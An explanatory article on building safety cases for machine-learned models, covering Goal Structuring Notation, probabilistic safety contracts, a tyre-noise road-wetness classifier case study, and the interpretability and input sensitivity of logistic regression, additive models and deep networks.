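# Explainability, predictability and input sensitivity of statistical models and deep neural networks in safety cases

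## What does a safety case ask of a model learned from data?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it, and some developers of large AI systems now include safety cases in their safety policies. Engineers start writing the safety case when they start the design, and they revise it until the system goes out of service. An assessor decides whether the argument holds. The argument applies only to the stated use, so a safety case for driving a vehicle on roads does not cover driving it across a rough field.

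Engineers developed this practice for machinery and hand-written software. It is less suited to a model learned from data, which is a function whose parameters a computer has fitted to examples. How much less suited it is depends on the kind of model.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a stricter definition from an international standard, in which a claim sets limits on a clearly defined property of the system and on the uncertainty about that property. The limits on uncertainty matter a good deal for learned models. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement that the author does not support but that must be true for the argument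 to work.

Many engineers draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, references to evidence as "solutions" in circles, and the reasoning step between a goal and its sub-goals as a "strategy" in a parallelogram. A small case on three levels, pieced together from the standard's sample elements, might read:

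- **Top claim:** the control system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy is to show that the design eliminates every hazard on a list, and the assumption is that the list contains all credible hazards.
  - **Sub-claim:** the design eliminates hazard H1 (with a sub-claim of the same form for each other hazard).
    - **Evidence:** the fault tree for H1, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause it.

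If a reviewer thinks of a hazard that is missing from the list, the top claim is no longer supported, even though every fault tree is still correct. Writing down the assumption that the list is complete lets the reviewer challenge it. The notation only makes that challenge possible, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

### Where the specification goes missing

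A program might be required to open a relief valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. An engineer writes that requirement, a programmer writes a line of code that compares the pressure with 8, and a reviewer can check that line against the requirement. Reviewers can also look for code that would be wrong under any requirement, such as a division by zero.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that training data stand in for the detailed specification, because nobody can write down the correct output for every input except in the most trivial applications. For example, the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Engineers first have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the model must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Even then, they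 have no rule for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, which is the main reason to train a model.

The safety case therefore needs branches that a case for ordinary software does not. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) sets out an argument whose top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements. One branch below it claims that the requirements are complete. This rests partly on a sub-claim that engineers have defined the range of possible inputs well enough, and the evidence for that includes a standard vocabulary for describing scenes and a record of conditions that have caused trouble before. Another branch addresses whether the training examples represent the place where the system will work and whether their labels are right. A wrong label in the training set is roughly equivalent to a misprint in the valve program's specification.

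A learned model can cause an accident even when its code has no bugs and no part is broken. The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, meaning hardware faults and systematic errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function that works as built is not good enough. Its term for the circumstances that expose the weakness is "triggering conditions". Burton considers ISO 21448 the better fit for a trained model. When he wrote, the first standards specifically for machine learning in safety-related systems, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, were still in preparation.

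### Two kinds of model

Logistic regression is a standard example of a simple model, meaning one whose form a person can inspect. It turns n input numbers x₁ to xₙ into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Training sets the weights b₀ to bₙ. The score s is a weighted sum, and the outer formula maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Raising any input xᵢ by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(bᵢ), whatever the values of the other inputs, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

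A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before:

f(x) = f_L( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … ), where each layer is f_k(z) = σ(W_k z + c_k)

Here L is the number of layers, W_k is a table of weights, c_k is a list of constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each step is easy arithmetic, but the effect of a weight in the first layer depends on the input and on the weights in all the later layers, so a reader cannot assign a meaning to any single weight.

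A network with L = 1 and the logistic function as σ is a logistic regression. Neural networks and logistic regressions are both statistical models in the broad sense, functions with parameters fitted to data, and they differ in degree, not in kind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) accepts that a network with no hidden layers could count as transparent, and attributes the usual division between simple and opaque models partly to convention, since people rarely deploy such small networks.

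Many models fall between the two. An additive model replaces each term b₁x₁ with a curve s₁(x₁), so risk can fall with age and then rise again, for example, but each input still contributes separately to the total. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that additive models keep much of the readability of linear ones because they leave out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A small decision tree has interactions, but a person can follow them from branch to branch. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has both curves and interactions, as a deep network does, and is about as unreadable. A prototype classifier is among the simpler models. It stores one or a few typical examples of each class and gives a new input the class of the nearest example.

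### Explainability, predictability and sensitivity

People who prefer simple models for safety work tend to credit them with three virtues at once, but these are separate properties that a safety case uses in different places.

Explainability is how far someone can state the factors behind a model's outputs in a form that people understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method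 that accounts for a finished model's output. Lipton puts them in another category because they often do not reveal how the model works. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three levels and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

Predictability is how well someone can state in advance what the model will output on untried inputs and whether that output will be right. Someone can use a formula to calculate the output without knowing whether it will be right.

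Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 (2023), a standard on the robustness of neural networks, lists sensitivity separately from stability. A draft of part 3 defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanging output under specified disturbances of the input. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, who have built a safety argument, count explainability and robustness to small changes as separate advantages of their tyre-noise classifier.

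A model can easily have one property without the others. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* holds that a linear regression is always simulatable and a neural network never is. Lipton rejects this, and his argument is stronger. At ten seconds per multiplication, checking one prediction of a logistic regression with 5,000 inputs by hand would take about fourteen hours, while a compact neural network might take minutes. The logistic regression is still very predictable in the first sense, because anyone can tell without running a test how a one-unit change in a given input will change the score, whatever the input values.

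It may also be highly sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each of the 5,000 inputs shifts by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5. That is enough to raise the probability from about 8% to about 92%.

A deep network with fixed weights and no randomness is deterministic, so it always returns the same answer for the same image. This repeatability helps engineers reproduce faults, but it doesn't establish how the network will behave on future images in general. Nobody can understand how the network reaches its answers by reading its weights, and usually the only way to learn its output on a new image is to run it on that image.

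An interpretable model can still be manipulated. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company whose 2011 report said it used logistic regression partly for its interpretability. Borrowers could improve one of the model's inputs, the debt ratio, by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same. This raised their scores without changing their ability to repay.

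### The safety contract

If no one can list the correct outputs, the safety case needs some other statement of what the model must do. Burton uses a contract, which he and colleagues first published in 2019:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

I is the set of all possible inputs and M(i) is the system's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as daylight, a clean lens and a speed below 50 km/h. G stands for the guarantees, for instance that the system locates every hazardous object to within 20 centimetres. The arrow means "implies", so whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees. The contract does not cover inputs that fail the assumptions. Engineers can therefore make it easier to keep by narrowing A, but people are then allowed to use the system in fewer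 places.

The guarantees can cover more than accuracy. Burton's list includes robustness to small changes, such as sensor noise or different lighting, and calibrated confidence values. For example, about 80% of the objects that a model reports with a confidence of 0.8 should really be there.

Ideally, developers would prove this contract, but they rarely do, for several reasons. First, there are far too many inputs to test. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,000 different values. A mathematical proof could in principle cover them all at once, but it needs A and G as precise conditions on the numbers, and nobody has such a condition for "contains a pedestrian". This second problem also affects simple models. From the formula of a logistic regression, one can prove that the output stays below some value over a whole range of inputs, but not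 that the road outside is dry. Third, the contract, read strictly, is false for most realistic models, because it covers every input and these models always make some errors.

Burton therefore moves to a weaker, probabilistic condition:

P( G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. With AC at 0.999, the system may fail on one input in a thousand. To get the left-hand side, one adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that meet both the assumptions and the guarantees, and divides by the total probability of the inputs that meet the assumptions. Each input counts according to how often it turns up in use, which has awkward consequences. Here is a detector with invented figures:

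| Weather | Failure rate | Share of inputs, mild winter | Share of inputs, hard winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.01% | 90% | 81% |
| Rain | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| Snow | 5% | 1% | 10% |

The detector passes in the mild winter, with an overall failure rate of 0.068%, but in the hard winter the rate rises to about 0.52%, five times the limit. Both columns use the same model, so the increase is due only to the weather.

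Burton says that the distribution of inputs can never be perfectly characterised for systems as complex as city traffic, so engineers estimate the failure rate by testing. They run the system on test inputs that meet the assumptions, divide the number of failures by the number of tests, and check that one minus this rate exceeds AC. The calculation gives every test input equal weight, so the test set has to have the same distribution of inputs as the operating domain. A stricter target also needs a more exact estimate.

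Burton calls the inference from that measured rate to the real one a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. He expects direct testing alone to leave it too large in most cases. The three properties can reduce it in different ways. If engineers can bound the model's sensitivity, each test result also covers nearby inputs. An expert who can read the model may find a wrong rule that no test triggered. If someone can predict the output for a whole range of inputs, engineers can focus their tests on other ranges.

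## How was a safety case made for a simple learned model in a car?

In 2021 Burton and colleagues at the Munich research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche published a safety case for a classifier that uses tyre noise to detect whether the road is dry. They chose a prototype classifier and argue that this made the safety case easier to build. The choice did help with some parts of the case, but the others stayed about as hard as they would be for any model learned from data.

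### The one dangerous error

Microphones inside the wheel housings record road noise, which the classifier labels "dry" or "not dry" in real time. A road counts as dry only if there is nothing between the tyre and the surface. The car's controllers use the result to adjust systems such as the suspension and the spoiler. Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* describes a related product, the Wet Mode of the 911, in which acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings detect spray and the car warns the driver. Burton and colleagues do not name a product, so it is unclear whether the two systems share a classifier.

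The safety requirement is that the classifier must not report "dry" when the road is not dry, because the controllers may then choose settings that need more grip than the road provides. The requirement does not cover the opposite error, reporting "not dry" on a dry road, because that only makes the controllers choose unnecessarily cautious settings, which slightly reduces the car's performance.

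A classifier that always output "not dry" would meet this requirement but be useless. Still, having one output that is always safe helps a great deal, because the system can fall back on it whenever the sound is ambiguous. A pedestrian detector has no such output, because if it reported a pedestrian whenever the image was unclear, the car might brake hard on a motorway.

### What ASIL B means

The requirement has the rating ASIL B. ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the scale that ISO 26262 uses to set how rigorously engineers must work on a safety requirement, from A (least) to D (most). Below A comes QM, for "quality management", where a carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, work through the method for the American road safety agency. Engineers take each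 hazard in each driving situation and rate it on three scales:

| Rating | Severity of harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
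| 4 | – | High probability | – |

ISO 26262 uses a lookup table to turn the three ratings into a level, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total below 7 gives QM, 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D. For example, Becker and colleagues give ratings of 3, 4 and 3 to a car that drifts out of its lane at more than 100 km/h while the driver isn't paying attention. The total is 10, so the level is D. If different situations give different levels for the same hazard, the highest one applies.

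Six combinations of ratings add up to 8. Burton and colleagues don't publish the ratings behind their B, so it might describe rare skids that could kill and that few drivers can control (3 + 2 + 3), or common skids that would cause less serious injuries and that drivers can normally control (2 + 4 + 2).

An earlier version of the classifier needed only QM because the controllers limited how far they acted on its output, so a wrong "dry" could do little harm. The team then considered loosening those limits to get more benefit from the function, which raised the rating to ASIL B. The rating could have risen without any change to the classifier, since the ASIL depends on how the rest of the car uses its output. The ASIL also doesn't specify how often a classifier may be wrong.

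### From tyre noise to an answer

The algorithm is called Adaptive Generalised Learning Vector Quantisation (AGLVQ). Graeber, Vetter and colleagues introduced it in *AGLVQ* (2021) as an extension of an older method, GLVQ. Two of them, Torben Graeber and Michael Unterreiner, also worked on the safety case.

The first step turns the sound into a list of numbers, called features. Burton and colleagues don't list the features they used. In a related experiment, Graeber and colleagues used 64 features to tell how worn a tyre was from its noise. Each feature was the logarithm of the sound energy in one frequency band.

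Next, training produces a prototype for each class, which is a typical list of features for a dry or a non-dry road. For every training recording the computer measures d⁺, the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d⁻, the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. It combines them as

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

The number μ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the correct prototype is closer. Training moves the prototypes to make μ as low as possible over all the recordings.

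Tyres get louder as a car speeds up, so a fixed prototype would suit only one speed. The "adaptive" part of AGLVQ is a polynomial that shifts the prototype according to the context:

w(c) = w_s + a·c + b·c² + …

Here w_s is the fixed prototype, c is a context value such as speed, and training fits a and b separately for each feature. With several context values, each has its own polynomial, and the model adds the shifts.

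While the car is driving, the system extracts the features of the current sound, shifts the dry prototype to fit the context, and measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two. The system outputs "dry" if the distance is below a threshold and "not dry" otherwise.

In an invented example with two features, the fixed dry prototype is (30, 20) and the polynomial adds 0.08 and 0.04 for each km/h, so at 100 km/h the prototype moves to (38, 24). The distance threshold is 3. A dry road that gives (40, 25) is about 2.2 away from the shifted prototype, so the system reports "dry". Without the shift, the distance would be about 11 and the system would wrongly report "not dry". A wet road that gives (42, 27) is 5 away from the shifted prototype, so the system reports "not dry".

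The threshold makes this stricter than picking the nearest prototype at any distance. A sound counts as "dry" only if it is within the threshold distance of one point, and all other sounds count as "not dry", including kinds that nobody has recorded. The system also combines results from several microphones and moments before it reports "dry", and it chooses "not dry" if they conflict. That should work well when a stone hits one wheel arch, but it will help less when a wet surface sounds dry at all four wheels.

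### The claims

The team drew the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claims, in plain words, are:

- **Top claim:** the classifier meets its technical requirements, especially the one about false "dry" answers.
  - The engineers understand the operating domain well enough, and the technical requirements are complete.
  - The training data cover the critical conditions.
  - The chosen type of model is capable of the task.
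    - Its strengths suit the task.
    - Countermeasures deal with its known weaknesses.
  - The trained classifier performs well enough.
  - It keeps working when the surroundings or the vehicle's configuration differ from those in development.

Alongside this, the team had to show that the hardware and the ordinary software met the ISO 26262 guidelines for ASIL B.

The first sub-claim took a lot of work that had nothing to do with the type of model. The engineers listed what can change the sound on its way to the microphone and sorted it into three groups: the tyre, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound. They split each group into properties, such as the tyre's rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions. Even for this fairly simple function, there were too many combinations of these properties to test. Ten properties with five values each, for instance, would give almost ten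 million combinations.

The engineers used expert knowledge to shorten the list. For example, they tested only the smallest and largest tyres, and left out combinations of properties where they could find no effect beyond those of each property alone. These cuts could hide a problem, so they also drove the car on test tracks and public roads. When a result didn't fit their list of properties, they revised the list.

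The safety case also covered the signal processing, because no classifier could recover the difference between a wet and a dry sound if compression or feature extraction removed it. The evidence included a mathematical analysis of what the compression loses and a check that dry and non-dry sounds did not have similar features.

### What the choice of model contributed

A prototype has the same form as the features of a real recording, so acoustic experts could look at the dry prototype and judge whether it resembled the sound of a dry road. This is easier with AGLVQ than with some related methods. Training only to separate the classes can produce prototypes that separate them well but no longer resemble real data. To counter this, Graeber and colleagues add a second term to the training objective that penalises differences between the prototypes and the recordings.

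The engineers could also inspect the decision region (the set of feature values that count as "dry") and how the polynomial moves it. Burton and colleagues report that this inspection uncovered potential error patterns.

The third contribution was a smaller field test programme. In this classifier, a small change in the features can cause only a small change in the distance to the prototype. The team found no region where the model amplifies a small change into a drastic one, and contrasted this with neural networks. They concluded that they could study the effect of a factor such as tread depth with far fewer tests, and that they could drop some factors from the test coverage analysis. They don't say how many tests this saved.

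This last argument is weaker than the other two. The model is smooth from the features to the distance, but the step from the tread to the features depends on physics and signal processing, so the classifier can't guarantee that a half-worn tyre sounds like something between a new tyre and a bald one. A smooth distance could also be safe for the smallest and largest tyres but dip below the threshold for a size in between. To rule that out, engineers need either a bound on how fast the distance can change or good knowledge of tyre acoustics. The team relied on acoustic knowledge and then checked it on the road, which is reasonable, but it means the argument rests only partly on the type of model. The final answer also still jumps from "not dry" to "dry" wherever the distance crosses the threshold.

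### The weaknesses the team found

The model generalised poorly to completely new types of road surface because it has only one prototype for "dry", and the polynomial could not adapt that prototype to cover them. Because of the threshold, this mainly makes the classifier less useful, as it labels a dry road with an unfamiliar sound "not dry". The dangerous error is labelling an unfamiliar wet surface "dry" because it sounds like an ordinary dry one. Widening the threshold would allow the classifier to recognise more dry roads, but would also produce more false "dry" answers. The engineers set the threshold by checking the classifier's error rates for each class on the test data.

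The second weakness is more worrying because it makes the system more likely to report "dry" when the road is not dry, which is the dangerous error. In some situations the polynomial moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region of non-dry sounds. In the example above, suppose the polynomial puts the prototype at (40, 26) instead of (38, 24). The wet road at (42, 27) is then only about 2.2 from the prototype, so the system reports "dry".

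Experiments by Graeber and colleagues suggest that a polynomial may fail when signals change with the context in a complicated way. On artificial signals of this kind, the version with a polynomial classified only 65% correctly, compared with 64% without any adaptation and 100% with a neural network in place of the polynomial. On real tyre noise, the simpler polynomial version was about as accurate as the network version at telling three levels of tread wear apart (80.8% and 80.4%). But the polynomial version's accuracy on the training data was 95%, and the 14-point gap suggests that such a model may be less reliable on new recordings.

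Finally, the classifier had no proper measure of its own uncertainty. The distance to the prototype is a rough substitute, but it ignores correlations between features. For example, if two frequency bands nearly always rise and fall together, a sound in which one rises and the other falls is very unusual, but it may still be close to the prototype.

Burton and colleagues proposed adding a method for estimating the uncertainty of each answer and a detector for sounds unlike anything in the training data. Both would run while the car is driving, and either could trigger the safe answer, "not dry". The team also mentioned the option of skewing the audio signals towards "not dry". These measures all belong under the sub-claim about known weaknesses, but the two additions were still proposals when the paper appeared.

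### Is the model really robust?

Burton and colleagues suggest that their classifier may be much less open to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to cause a wrong answer, but they say they did not investigate this. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues had already tested the same family of models on images of handwritten digits. They attacked each model in several ways and recorded the smallest change that caused an error, measured as a straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. The matrix variant in the table is a version of GLVQ that also learns how to weight and combine the features.

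| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median change needed | Accuracy with changes of up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 99% | 1.5 | 50% |
| GLVQ, 1 prototype per class | 83% | 1.5 | 49% |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per class | 95% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Matrix variant, 1 prototype per class | 88% | 0.5 | 3% |
| Matrix variant, 49 prototypes per class | 93% | 0.6 | 3% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that plain GLVQ is highly robust. That is fair for the version with 128 prototypes, but the version with one prototype per class did no better than the ordinary network, and the tyre-noise classifier has one prototype for "dry". When the attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3, GLVQ's accuracy fell to 2% with one prototype and 5% with 128. A deep network trained specifically against such attacks kept 93%. These tests used images of digits, so the figures don't carry over directly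 to tyre noise. But they show that "prototype classifiers are more robust than neural networks" is too broad a claim to use as evidence in a safety case.

The tyre-noise classifier uses the plain Euclidean distance, which is better for robustness than the matrix variant. But in the tread-wear experiment, adaptation raised the matrix variant's accuracy from 72.8% to 80.8%, and Graeber and colleagues saw no similar gain with the plain version. The plain distance also doesn't account for relations between features, which the matrix variant would partly fix. The team may therefore have had to choose between accuracy and robustness even within this small family of models, though their paper doesn't discuss this.

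The team could have calculated part of the answer. The wet road in the example is 5 away from the prototype and the threshold is 3, so no change of less than 2 in the features can change the classifier's output to "dry". They could have calculated this margin for every non-dry recording and included the smallest ones in the safety case. For prototype classifiers in general, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives efficient methods for computing the exact smallest change that causes an error.

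Such a margin applies to the features, not to the sound itself. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) makes this point about prototype classifiers that take their features from a deep network, which can turn a tiny change in the input into a huge change in the features. Ordinary signal processing amplifies changes much less, but if the features are logarithms, as in the tread-wear experiment, a little added noise in a nearly silent frequency band can still shift a feature by many decibels. Bands that quiet are probably rare next to a rolling tyre, and this would be easy to check.

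### No failure target and no outside review

The team never settled on a maximum rate at which the classifier could give a false "dry". They set acceptance criteria, such as a minimum accuracy for each class on every validation dataset, but published no values for them. ISO 26262 provided no target because it relies on qualitative measures for software. ISO 21448, then still in a preliminary version, requires a numerical target, but each project has to find its own. Burton and colleagues list when to stop testing and how detailed the description of the operating domain has to be as open questions. Without a numerical target, the team relied on qualitative arguments for robustness and extensive field tests. An assessor could conclude from this evidence that the engineers had been careful, but not whether to expect one false "dry" in a thousand wet journeys or in a million.

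They used the safety case mainly to discuss and evaluate their approach within the team, though they wrote it with outside assessors in mind. They recommend that a qualified third party examine it, but no such examination appears to be public. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the study. The lead author kept working on the missing target. The acceptance criterion in the safety contract comes from Burton's paper of the following year, and Burton, Hellert and colleagues discuss how to derive such criteria for perception in automated driving.

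Burton and colleagues expect the same gap to matter more for a deep network. They could defend the tyre-noise classifier partly with qualitative arguments, because experts could look at the prototype and follow the calculation. They say a deep network is too complex and opaque for many of those arguments, so its safety case would have to rely more on numerical targets and criteria for choosing training data. They want future standards to set different requirements for different types of model.

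## How far can people understand what each kind of model has learned?

Acoustic experts could judge the prototype in the tyre-noise classifier because it had the same form as a real recording. Most simple models have coefficients or curves to interpret instead, and a deep network has millions of weights.

### Reading a coefficient and a curve

The score in a logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, and its weights are also called coefficients. The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its input. A coefficient of 0.02 per year of age is the same as 0.2 per decade, so the largest coefficient doesn't necessarily belong to the most important input. A coefficient also makes the input's effect on the log-odds linear, so if ten more years add 0.2 at age 20, they also add 0.2 at age 80.

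An additive model replaces the line with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained one on hospital records to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die. The records covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The model has one term for each of 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The height of a curve is the number of points that the input adds to the log-odds. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so positive points mean a higher risk than average. This is what the age curve gives for a patient whose other inputs add nothing, if the baseline risk is 10%:

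| Age | Points | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 11.9% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, which a single coefficient for age would have hidden. Caruana and colleagues guess that retirement may explain the first jump, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

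The curve for heart rate revealed a gap in the data. For 91% of patients the record contained a zero, which meant that nobody had measured the heart rate or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve in that range. If a hospital began to enter every normal heart rate, most of its patients would fall in that range.

### The asthma rule

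In the mid-1990s, a large research project used the pneumonia data to try to predict patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The project also tried a less accurate system that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

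The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. But because of this pattern, a hospital that used the model to decide who gets a bed would send these patients home.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, and the networks could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could correct it by changing one weight.

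Two decades later, the additive model learned the same rule. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patterns have the same cause as the rule.

An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model with the dangerous rule therefore scores better on them than a corrected one. The curve alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong either. A reader also has to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the model is for. In a set of slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is good for a health insurer and needs repair only if doctors want to use it to decide on treatment.

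The researchers could have looked for the asthma rule in the neural networks without understanding the weights, by switching the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" for each patient and comparing the predictions. This works for any question that someone thinks to ask. The additive model's curve showed what the model had learned about chest pain even though nobody had thought to ask about it.

### Where reading a simple model goes wrong

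Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a small example in which an input without any signal gets a large weight. They work with brain recordings. Suppose that sensor 1 picks up the brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, while sensor 2 picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so x₁ − x₂ = s

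The best linear model gives sensor 1 a weight of 1 and sensor 2 a weight of −1. It uses sensor 2 only to subtract the heartbeat, so a reader who takes a large weight as a sign of the brain signal will wrongly conclude that both sensors detect it.

The input that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, a person imagines moving the left or the right hand. This shifts the average of sensor 1 to 1.5 or −1.5 and does not change the average of sensor 2, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. Sensor 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, and sensor 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1.

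These weights describe the model correctly. A safety engineer needs to know that if sensor 2 in the first example fails and reads zero, the output becomes s + d, which includes the whole heartbeat. But it is a mistake to treat the weight as a fact about the brain. A reviewer who made the same mistake with tyre noise could reject a good classifier because it gave a large weight to a microphone that picks up only the engine.

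For linear models, Haufe and colleagues give a way to convert the weights into a measure of how strongly each input varies with the model's output, which shows which inputs carry the signal. In the first example, x₂ does not vary with s if the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal, so sensor 2 gets zero. In the second, the weights (1, 2) become (1, 0).

Correlation between inputs can also make the weights arbitrary. Suppose two temperature sensors, x₁ and x₂, always agreed in the training data. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ give the same output for every training example, such as 6 when both sensors read 3. If x₁ drifts to 4 while x₂ stays at 3, the outputs are 8, 7 and 16. Tests on similar data cannot distinguish these models, but anyone who reads the weights 10 and −8 will see that the third model is fragile. Additive models have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that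 some of their curves would change if the model were retrained with a correlated input added or removed.

The inputs may also be hard to interpret. "Number of bathrooms" needs no explanation, but only a specialist can judge a weight on the logarithm of the sound energy in one frequency band. Haufe and colleagues show that the problem they describe also affects calculated features like this one. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may compare activity before and after the stimulus, and so give weight to both. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus occurred.

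Models also become harder to understand as they grow. A decision tree with five yes-or-no questions on every path has up to 32 paths, and one with fifteen has up to 32,768. Following one path is still easy, but nobody will review them all. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) notes that people struggle to understand any of the supposedly interpretable models once it has too many inputs.

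Caruana and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they call it surprisingly intelligible. To show this, they list the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, with a predicted risk of about 93%, all six terms are drugs, most of them for cancer or its side effects, which would make sense to a doctor. But the six terms together add only about 1.5 to the log-odds, and raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9. More than two thirds of the increase therefore comes from terms not on the list.

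### Do people notice errors when they can see the model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, some had a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

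The participants with the visible two-input model were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than participants with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs, although they would have done better, on average, by copying the predictions.

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment was far too high.

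| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Corrections to the price of the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Smaller when the coefficients were visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Smaller when the coefficients were visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller with visible coefficients, but no clear difference with the warning |

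Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. The results of experiments 3 and 4 fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

The experiments cover one task and one kind of model, and the participants were laypeople, so engineers or doctors might do better. Still, the results are a good reason to test the claim "the operator will notice errors because the model is transparent" on operators before putting it in a safety case. A warning about unusual inputs would be a better use of effort, and it doesn't require a simple model.

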